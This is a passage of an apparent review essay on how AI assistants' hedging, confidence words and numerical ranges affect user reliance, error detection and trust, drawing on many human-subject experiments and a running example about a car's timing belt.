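Numbers are also more neutral than words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* explains that words do more than numbers to direct attention towards an event happening or not happening. Kent worried that calling an important event with a 30% chance "unlikely" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended. "It's unlikely to be a belt" gives the owner a reason to stop thinking about belts, while "There's a 30% chance it's a belt" gives them a reason to check.

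The main objection to stating confidence as a percentage is false precision. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate their confidence in the same answers several times, changing the wording of the request but not its meaning. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone. The second digit of "73%" therefore means very little. But readers may take an exact figure as a sign of expertise, and Meyer and colleagues warn that they may trust it too much.

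Numbers from a model can still be useful, although stated percentages were the worst-calibrated form of confidence in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of small and medium-sized models. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to state their confidence along with each answer, the calibration errors were only 0.03 and 0.05, and the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.94. That test covered just 99 trivia questions, and each model got fewer than ten wrong, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

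False precision is a stronger objection to exact figures than to numbers in general, because an assistant could give a range, such as "Probably a chain (60–80%)". Readers seem to notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges beside "very likely", the gap between people's own lowest and highest values shrank from 23 points to 11.

A range beside every claim in a long answer would be tiresome to read, and the poets would be right to object. It makes more sense to give a range where a decision depends on the claim, as the owner's decision does, and to use words elsewhere.

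### What a rule would have to specify

If a developer requires its assistant to use "calibrated language", nobody can check whether it complies until the developer decides how to convert that language into numbers. To do this, the developer has to decide which readers' interpretations count, in each language the assistant uses, and measure those interpretations with real people. It also has to choose between matching the average reader and keeping most readers close to the target. For example, if the assistant means 70% and uses a hedge that half the readers take as 50% and half as 90%, the average interpretation is correct but every reader is off by 20 percentage points.

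The rule must also specify whether the wording should match how often the model's answers are correct or how confident the model is internally, since a model that is confidently wrong can meet only the second standard.

One testable version would require that between 65% and 75% of the answers that a panel of users rates as about 70% likely to be correct are in fact correct. The test needs many answers, because an assistant that is right 70% of the time could easily score 61% or 79% by luck in a sample of 100. With 1,000 answers, its score would usually fall between 67% and 73%.

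Finally, the rule has to cover every form of wording the assistant might use, including stacked hedges and sentences with no hedge. Yeh and colleagues told their raters to score unhedged sentences close to 100. Under a rule that did the same, "The engine has a chain" would count as a violation if the assistant was only 70% sure, even if the user had asked for no hedging. If the rule assigned no number to unhedged sentences, an assistant could pass the test by never hedging.

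## How wording changes whether people rely on an answer

Someone who reads "probably a chain" still has to decide what to do about it. The owner of the used car can accept the answer and skip the belt job, or reject it and look in the service schedule. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and each of the two possible mistakes has its own name:

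| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate | Underreliance |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate |

Hedges usually make people accept fewer answers, but this doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose an assistant gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and users accept 80% of each. They make 50 good decisions by accepting 40 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If hedging lowers acceptance to 60% for both, they accept 30 right answers and reject 20 wrong ones, which is still 50 good decisions. The users are more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If acceptance instead falls to 70% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, they accept 35 right answers and reject 30 wrong ones, making 65 good decisions.

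In general:

change in good decisions = (W × w) − (R × r)

When half of an assistant's answers are wrong, a hedge helps only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than the rate for right ones. When 90 of every 100 answers are right, the drop for wrong answers has to be more than nine times as large as the drop for right ones, because there are nine times as many right answers.

The formula gives the two mistakes equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. If the car's owner rejects a right answer, they waste ten minutes on the service schedule. If they accept a wrong one, the expected loss is a fifth of $4,000, or $800. A hedge could therefore be useful to this owner even if it made them suspicious of everything. Someone settling a bet about the height of a mountain has much less reason to want one.

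### First-person and impersonal hedges

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as coming from an invented search engine called "AI system A". The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in each answer or search the web themselves.

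One group saw answers without hedges, and another had no assistant. In the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Same answer as the assistant | Correct answer |
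|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the assistant and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. The assistant was wrong half the time, and people without it were the most accurate, so the hedges mostly undid harm that its answers had caused.

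The randomly placed hedges probably made people more accurate by prompting them to check answers, even though the hedges gave no information about which answers were right. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A web search can separate right answers from wrong ones. If this is how the hedges worked, they would do little for users who can't check the answers or don't intend to.

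In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also looked at the assistant's right and wrong answers separately. A first-person hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48%, and of right answers from 92% to 89%. An impersonal hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, and of right answers from 95% to 83%. Both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, but with impersonal hedges the difference was only about four percentage points.

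First-person hedges had the larger effect on the group as a whole, but impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers that contained them. This seems to be because first-person hedges also changed how people treated answers without hedges. When the assistant gave a wrong answer with no hedge, people in the first-person group still got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw only plain answers. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that "I'm not sure" made people wary of the assistant, whereas people who read "it's not clear" were wary of that particular answer.

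Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group given plain answers and 3.36 for the impersonal group.

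General wariness helped people in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. With a more accurate assistant, it would lead people to reject many more right answers. A hedge that makes users wary of only the answer it is attached to would better help them decide which answers to check.

### Flat statements, boosters and degrees of doubt

One participant told Kim and colleagues that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." The effect of asking an assistant not to hedge depends heavily on whether plain statements sound confident to users, or only statements with a word like "definitely".

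Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, in which an AI agent named Marvin helped the players. In one version, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. When the opening expressed either certainty or neither certainty nor doubt, they relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time in each case. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

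So these players treated "It's…" much like "I'm certain it's…". If an assistant removes every sign of doubt because a user asked for no hedging, readers may not take the plain sentence as neutral. The difference between hedged and unhedged openings is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because the players had no other information to judge by and could look answers up without penalty.

In three further versions, each with 25 new players, people saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Relying on an answer therefore scored better on average than looking it up whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

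When Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players relied on 99% of the answers with boosters and about 1% of those with hedges after about 20 rounds. The researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so these figures slightly overstate how well players learned.

In the overconfident version, five of Marvin's first 20 answers combined a booster with a wrong capital. During those rounds, players relied on 81% of the answers with boosters, although only 66% of answers with boosters were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance. Many individual decisions turned out badly, but the wording was at fault, and the players were using the available information fairly sensibly. Someone who knew none of the capitals would have gained an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer by relying on every answer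 with a booster, and nothing by looking them all up.

The damage also lasted. Even after Marvin's wording became reliable, these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. Another group saw five early answers that were right but hedged. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. People seem to forgive an assistant more easily for hedging right answers than for sounding sure of wrong ones, at least over 50 rounds.

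Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a language model whose wording conveyed high, medium or low uncertainty. Their examples range from "It could be" to "I'm sure that", and they expressed the medium level in plain text. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

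Players did better with plain wording than with heavily doubtful wording, which gives some support to people who find hedges a nuisance. But each player saw only one level of uncertainty, so they could not tell from the wording which suggestions to doubt. A hedge on every suggestion is filler, so it makes sense that players did better without it.

### Noticing errors and checking sources

Wording can also affect whether people notice errors in an AI's explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 people and showed each person one picture with a short story, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's explanation. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps"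 in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but it hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Researchers who surveyed users only about trust would have missed the drop in error reporting.

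The drop from neutral to confident is about twice the drop from hedged to neutral, which suggests that adding boosters does more harm than removing hedges. But the neutral explanations still contained hedges such as "likely" and "suggests", so the experiment can't show how a hedge-free explanation would compare.

The averages in the table's first column are too low to come from flawed explanations alone. People reported errors in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. The averages appear to include the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of people also reported an error. So part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. False alarms are unlikely to account for all of it, though, because Park and colleagues find the clearest effect of tone on explanations with a missing step.

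A reader who doesn't spot an error may still find it by checking the source. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave participants quiz answers with a button for viewing the cited source. Participants clicked it for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. When they checked the source, they adopted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it was unrelated to.

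These are large differences, but the study was a pilot with six participants. Sohn and colleagues also report adoption by whether the source matched the answer, not by whether the answer was right, so their results can't fill in the four cells of the reliance table. Oddly, the published rates together imply that people adopted almost every unchecked answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of unchecked answers with a matching one, even though they couldn't tell which was which without clicking. The pilot is a reason to run a larger study, and its results should be given very little weight until someone does.

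Other evidence suggests that people look at sources however certain the assistant is. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) varied how certain an AI fact-checker was, whether it was right and how it explained itself. Participants used the underlying evidence in every condition, but less often when they had an explanation in ordinary prose.

Signs of doubt can even increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The study kept the wording the same and displayed the model's uncertainty as a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often than showing no uncertainty did. The diagram made people check less outside the system. None of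 the displays reliably improved accuracy.

One plausible reason is that marking some words as doubtful makes the rest look safe. If so, hedges could have the same effect. An assistant that says "probably" about one claim in a paragraph may lead readers to trust the claims around it more, which is fine only if those claims are reliable. But Villavicencio and colleagues did not test wording, and coloured shading encourages readers to scan in a way that prose doesn't.

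### Putting the hedge on the right answers

How much a hedge helps should depend on where the assistant puts it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A human helper who could see the finished pattern told an AI worker which piece to place where. The worker could see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" could fit more than one piece, and the worker often picked the wrong one while sounding confident.

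The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the UK, who took the helper's point of view and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions. In one version, the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, hedged about half of the wrong moves and no others. In another version, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty.

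| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a good deal even without a hedge, because people could compare the piece they had asked for with the piece the worker had placed.

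The researchers hedged some of the wrong moves, which cut acceptance of those moves from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the wrong moves they left unhedged also fell, from 51% to 37%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. None of the right moves had a hedge, so this result doesn't show how hedging a right answer affects acceptance.

No real assistant could follow this policy. It would have to know which of its moves were wrong, and in that case it could simply choose a different piece. The version with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty is closer to what a developer could build. Poelitz and colleagues had the model divide its belief among the 24 pieces, then measured how spread out that belief was, using entropy:

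H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to piece i. The researchers added a hedge when H was above 1.34. Probability split evenly among four pieces gives an H of 1.39, which is enough for a hedge, but an even split among three gives only 1.10.

Adding these hedges to wrong moves lowered acceptance of those moves from 57% to 41%, but the change wasn't significant. Adding them to right moves lowered acceptance of those moves from 87% to 49%. The researchers did not test that drop separately, and the drop across all right moves, hedged or not, narrowly missed significance. With only 42 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed a real effect. If anything, the hedges seem to have done more harm than good.

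About 36 of every 100 moves in the recordings were right. Using the formula for good decisions and the rates in the table, we can estimate that people would make about 56 good decisions per 100 moves with the description alone, 67 with hedges only on wrong moves, and 54 with hedges based on the model's uncertainty. If the same rates held for a worker that was right 90 times in 100, people would make 75 good decisions with the description alone and 59 with the model-based hedges added.

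Hedges based on a model's confidence might well help on factual questions, where that confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones much better than it did for the moves in this study. Here, the model's stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Of the moves that received a model-based hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% if the hedges had been placed at random. Nobody in this experiment saw hedges based on a more informative measure of confidence, so it didn't test whether those would help.

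Kim and colleagues' results still seem to conflict with this, since their randomly placed hedges improved accuracy. The difference may be that their participants could search the web, while people judging the puzzle recordings could ask for an explanation but got no reply. A badly placed hedge can still be useful if it sends someone to a good source, but a person who has only the assistant's words needs the hedge itself to be informative.

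Poelitz and colleagues say the earlier hedges reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". That is roughly true within the same group, where accuracy differed only slightly, and not significantly, between hedged and unhedged answers. It is wrong between groups, because people who saw first-person hedges were nine percentage points more accurate than people who saw none.

### From experiments to ordinary conversations

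Most of these experiments used short tasks and an assistant that participants had never used before and would never use again. The assistants were also wrong far more often than people would tolerate from a product. Half the answers in the two medical experiments and the citation pilot were wrong, as were nearly two-thirds of the puzzle moves. Anything that makes people suspicious looks better with assistants this unreliable than it would with one that is usually right.

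In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked instead at 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user carried on as if the answer were fine, checked it by asking something like "Are you sure?", or challenged it by disputing or correcting it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

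Hedges made little difference to whether users checked or challenged an answer. After allowing for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation, the ratio of users who checked to users who carried on was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers. If 20 users check an unhedged answer for every 100 who carry on, about 22 would check a hedged one. The ratio of users who challenged the answer to users who carried on was 1.04 times as high. Boosters had no clear association with checking, but users challenged answers that contained them slightly more often.

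The pattern also varied with the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were a little more likely to check an answer with uncertain wording but less likely to challenge it. The topic, the purpose of the first message and the stage of the conversation predicted what a user would do better than the features of the answer did, though neither set predicted it well. In the most scrutinized tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time.

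The transcripts record only what users typed next, so these results don't establish that the laboratory effects nearly vanish in ordinary use. If someone reads "probably a chain", closes the chat and opens the service schedule, the transcript doesn't show that they checked. Someone who looks it up and then returns with another question is counted as having carried on. The transcripts also leave out web searches, and searching the web was one of the main things that hedges changed in the medical experiment.

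Another difference is that experimenters put one conspicuous hedge at the start of an answer, while Biswas and Lin searched for uncertain words anywhere in it and found them in 62% of Grok's answers. A single "may" deep in an answer is unlikely to make anyone check it. Users may also have learned to ignore hedges, since most models' hedges don't track their confidence. And Biswas and Lin did not assign the wording at random, so assistants may have hedged more on difficult questions, where people would have queried the answer anyway. The study is good evidence that ordinary hedges seldom provoke a visible reaction, but it doesn't show how often they change what people do afterwards.

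Neither the experiments nor the transcripts separate out people who asked for answers without hedges. The experimenters chose which wording each participant saw. Someone who has switched hedging off might remember that a flat answer is only the assistant's best guess, and check it when it matters. They might equally have switched it off because they never check anything, or have forgotten the setting by the time they ask about the car.

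A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would let people choose whether they wanted hedges, then remove the hedges for a randomly chosen half of those who asked for none. If that half accepted more wrong answers than the other half, getting what they asked for would have left them worse off.

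## How wording changes how accurate and competent an assistant seems

A person can think an answer is probably right and still check it. If the owner of the used car believes with probability p that the engine has a chain, the expected loss from skipping the belt job is (1 − p) × $800. If the owner values the ten minutes needed to check the service schedule at $20, checking is worthwhile unless p is above 97.5%. Wording that raises the owner's belief from 70% to 90% therefore shouldn't change the decision, although a rise from 97% to 98% should.

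Experiments on reliance can miss large changes in what people believe, as well as changes in what they think of the assistant. A car owner who reads "probably a chain" might doubt the answer but think better of the assistant for admitting doubt, or might decide that it doesn't know much about cars.

### What the model knew and what readers believed

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on school-level and professional-level multiple-choice questions, and of a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. They chose questions ranging from low to high confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Each of 301 Americans then read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's confidence.

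In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two much better, but the explanations didn't reflect that confidence.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest style gave only the answer and the level of confidence. Each step up in expressed confidence raised people's estimates, whichever model wrote the explanation.

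Longer explanations also raised people's estimates of accuracy, although they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If a user asks for short answers without hedges, the shorter length therefore makes the answers less believable, while the lack of hedges makes them more believable.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording follows its internal confidence. For each question, they kept only the estimates from people who had seen the matching wording. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept estimates from people who saw "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and from people who saw "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

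| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

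For GPT-3.5, matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 70% of the calibration gap between readers and the model, and about 65% of the discrimination gap. For PaLM2, it closed about half of the calibration gap and a third of the discrimination gap. People who read GPT-4o's answers ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' calibration error was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649. That is still better than the default wording, but the improvement is only a little over half as large as with the best cut-offs.

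The explanations also differed in content as well as wording, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure, which sometimes produced arguments against the answer. In one short explanation, the model questioned option A and then said the correct answer was D. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less sure. The results were similar, so tone probably accounts for much of the effect.

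Better beliefs did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but they had nothing better to replace them with. The car's owner can check the service schedule, so the same improvement in belief could be much more useful there.

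### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and in the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought the adviser knew.

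Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in several earlier studies the more confident advisers were more accurate, so it may have been rational to believe them. Confident wording is a worse guide to an AI assistant's accuracy, because most models' wording is only loosely connected to their internal confidence.

Language models also seem to rate confident wording more highly. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave confident answers higher average scores than hedged ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. This matters if a developer uses one model to grade another's answers. Some of the paired answers also differed in content, so the hedges may not explain the whole gap.

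The heuristic also has exceptions among people. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which a confident tone inflated trust even in wrong answers, but tone barely affected trust in their own experiment.

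### Learning that a confident speaker was wrong

Confidence can backfire when people discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this with invented court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness was also wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left.

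The students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict with an uncertain witness who made the error as with a confident witness who made none.

In a second experiment, 103 people compared a confident witness and an uncertain one who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is.

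These cases were hypothetical, and the first sample was small. Sah and colleagues asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, and motivated them with lottery tickets for accuracy. A fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range for each photograph and expressed either high confidence, averaging about 95%, or low confidence, about 30%. The adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

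Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and others could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. All then rated the adviser's credibility.

| What people learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing about the adviser's accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

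The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a smaller study of 184 people, who all got free feedback, confidence also hurt advisers who were wrong, but this time it significantly helped those who were right. Advisers who were right scored 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when not.

The same wording can therefore help or harm an adviser's reputation, depending on what the listener learns about the adviser's accuracy. When people knew how accurate advisers were, accuracy mattered much more than confidence. When they didn't, advisers who were always wrong seemed just as credible as those who were always right.

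Without feedback, people also moved their estimates further towards confident advice, about 93% of the way compared with 60% for unconfident advice. With free feedback, how far they moved depended largely on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect. People judged the confident adviser who was always wrong especially harshly, but they didn't follow that adviser's suggestions significantly less than those of an unconfident adviser who was just as wrong.

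Among people who could buy feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The adviser's confidence made people less likely to find out whether the adviser was any good. If an assistant never hedges, users might likewise believe it more and check it less.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

"I'm not sure, but I think it's a chain" and "There's a 70% chance it's a chain" both express doubt, but only the first makes the speaker sound unsure. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated these two kinds of doubt in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people used advice based on betting odds to predict the results of sports games, then rated the advice and the adviser.

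*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, quotes the results for each wording:

| Wording | Rating compared with "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Chicago Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that the Chicago Cubs will win" | The same |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Higher |

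In another study, when people chose between an adviser who said flatly who would win and one who gave an approximate chance, more than 80% chose the one who gave the chance. People also liked hearing "I am very confident that". Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from expressing themselves confidently, but not from "communicating false certainty".

That conclusion suggests an assistant could satisfy some users who complain about hedging by dropping "I'm not sure" and keeping the probability. However, "probably" was rated poorly, which is awkward because it is the natural word for 70%. Avoiding the first person may also help. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024), a paper in *Cognition*, reports a related finding.

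People also seem willing to act on advice that states its uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of them, the advice came from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the adviser's best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, those who saw a range were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, although the difference was not always significant.

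Sports are an easy case. Everyone knows that a game could go either way, so someone who says flatly that the Cubs will win may seem naive. But the engine already has either a belt or a chain, so the assistant's 70% describes only what the assistant knows. The closest wording in the sports studies is "I am X% confident", which people rated no better than a flat prediction.

Official statistics describe something that is already true but that nobody has measured exactly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical and verbal ways of expressing doubt about such figures in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. One text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty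 and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Average rating in the first experiment | No uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, explicitly stating uncertainty in words reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, and giving a range reduced it by 0.15. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with words and barely changed with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for ranges in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures.

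The comparison is somewhat unfair to verbal hedges, because the range showed readers that the error was at most about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" left them to guess. But in the third experiment, a much wider range, from 17,000 to 215,000 around an estimate of 116,000, didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure either. Adding the milder words "estimated" or "around" also didn't reduce trust, but they apparently failed as hedges because they didn't make the figure seem any less certain.

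Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Showing a range of 3.7% to 4.1% beside the headline rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain, but had no significant effect on trust in the rate, the statisticians or the journalist.

If a figure is uncertain, readers should trust it a little less. The ideal hedge would make users doubt the answer by the right amount without making them think less of the assistant, and numerical ranges come closest to this in these experiments. However, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

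### Do users prefer decisive answers?

A company might reason that its assistant should avoid hedging because users prefer decisive answers and stop using products they don't like. The claim that users prefer decisive answers has some support. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that MBA students often ask professors not to use probabilities or say "it depends". In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again.

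But people who dislike "I'm not sure" don't necessarily want false certainty. Impersonal hedges didn't put participants off in the same experiment, and most people in the sports study chose the adviser who gave a probability.

There is little recent evidence about assistants in particular. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites Kim and colleagues' experiment and the Codenames study by Xu and colleagues to support the claim that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust and satisfaction. But the hedges did not depend on whether an answer was right in either experiment. The results show that some ways of expressing doubt are more popular than others, but not how much users would value hedges that indicated which answers to check.

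The second step in the company's reasoning is weaker. Users often rate an answer before they know whether it is right, which resembles the no-feedback condition in Sah and colleagues' experiment. A confident tone helped advisers in that condition, but it hurt advisers whose errors became known. A company that relies on immediate ratings could therefore choose a style that later reduces users' trust.

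How much credibility an assistant loses by sounding confident when it is wrong depends on how often it is wrong. In Sah and colleagues' free-feedback condition, an adviser who was always wrong scored 0.59 points lower if confident. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an assistant's credibility is an average over its right and wrong answers, and that users discover every error. An assistant that is wrong 40% of the time would then lose about 0.24 points by sounding confident about its wrong answers instead of hedging them all. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would lose only 0.03 points.

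On this estimate, makers would lose less by removing hedges as their assistants become more accurate. But it gives all errors equal weight, and a snapped belt would probably damage trust much more than a wrong answer about a film.

Users also have to discover the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how trust changes over several conversations. In the first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The students learned the correct answer after each one.

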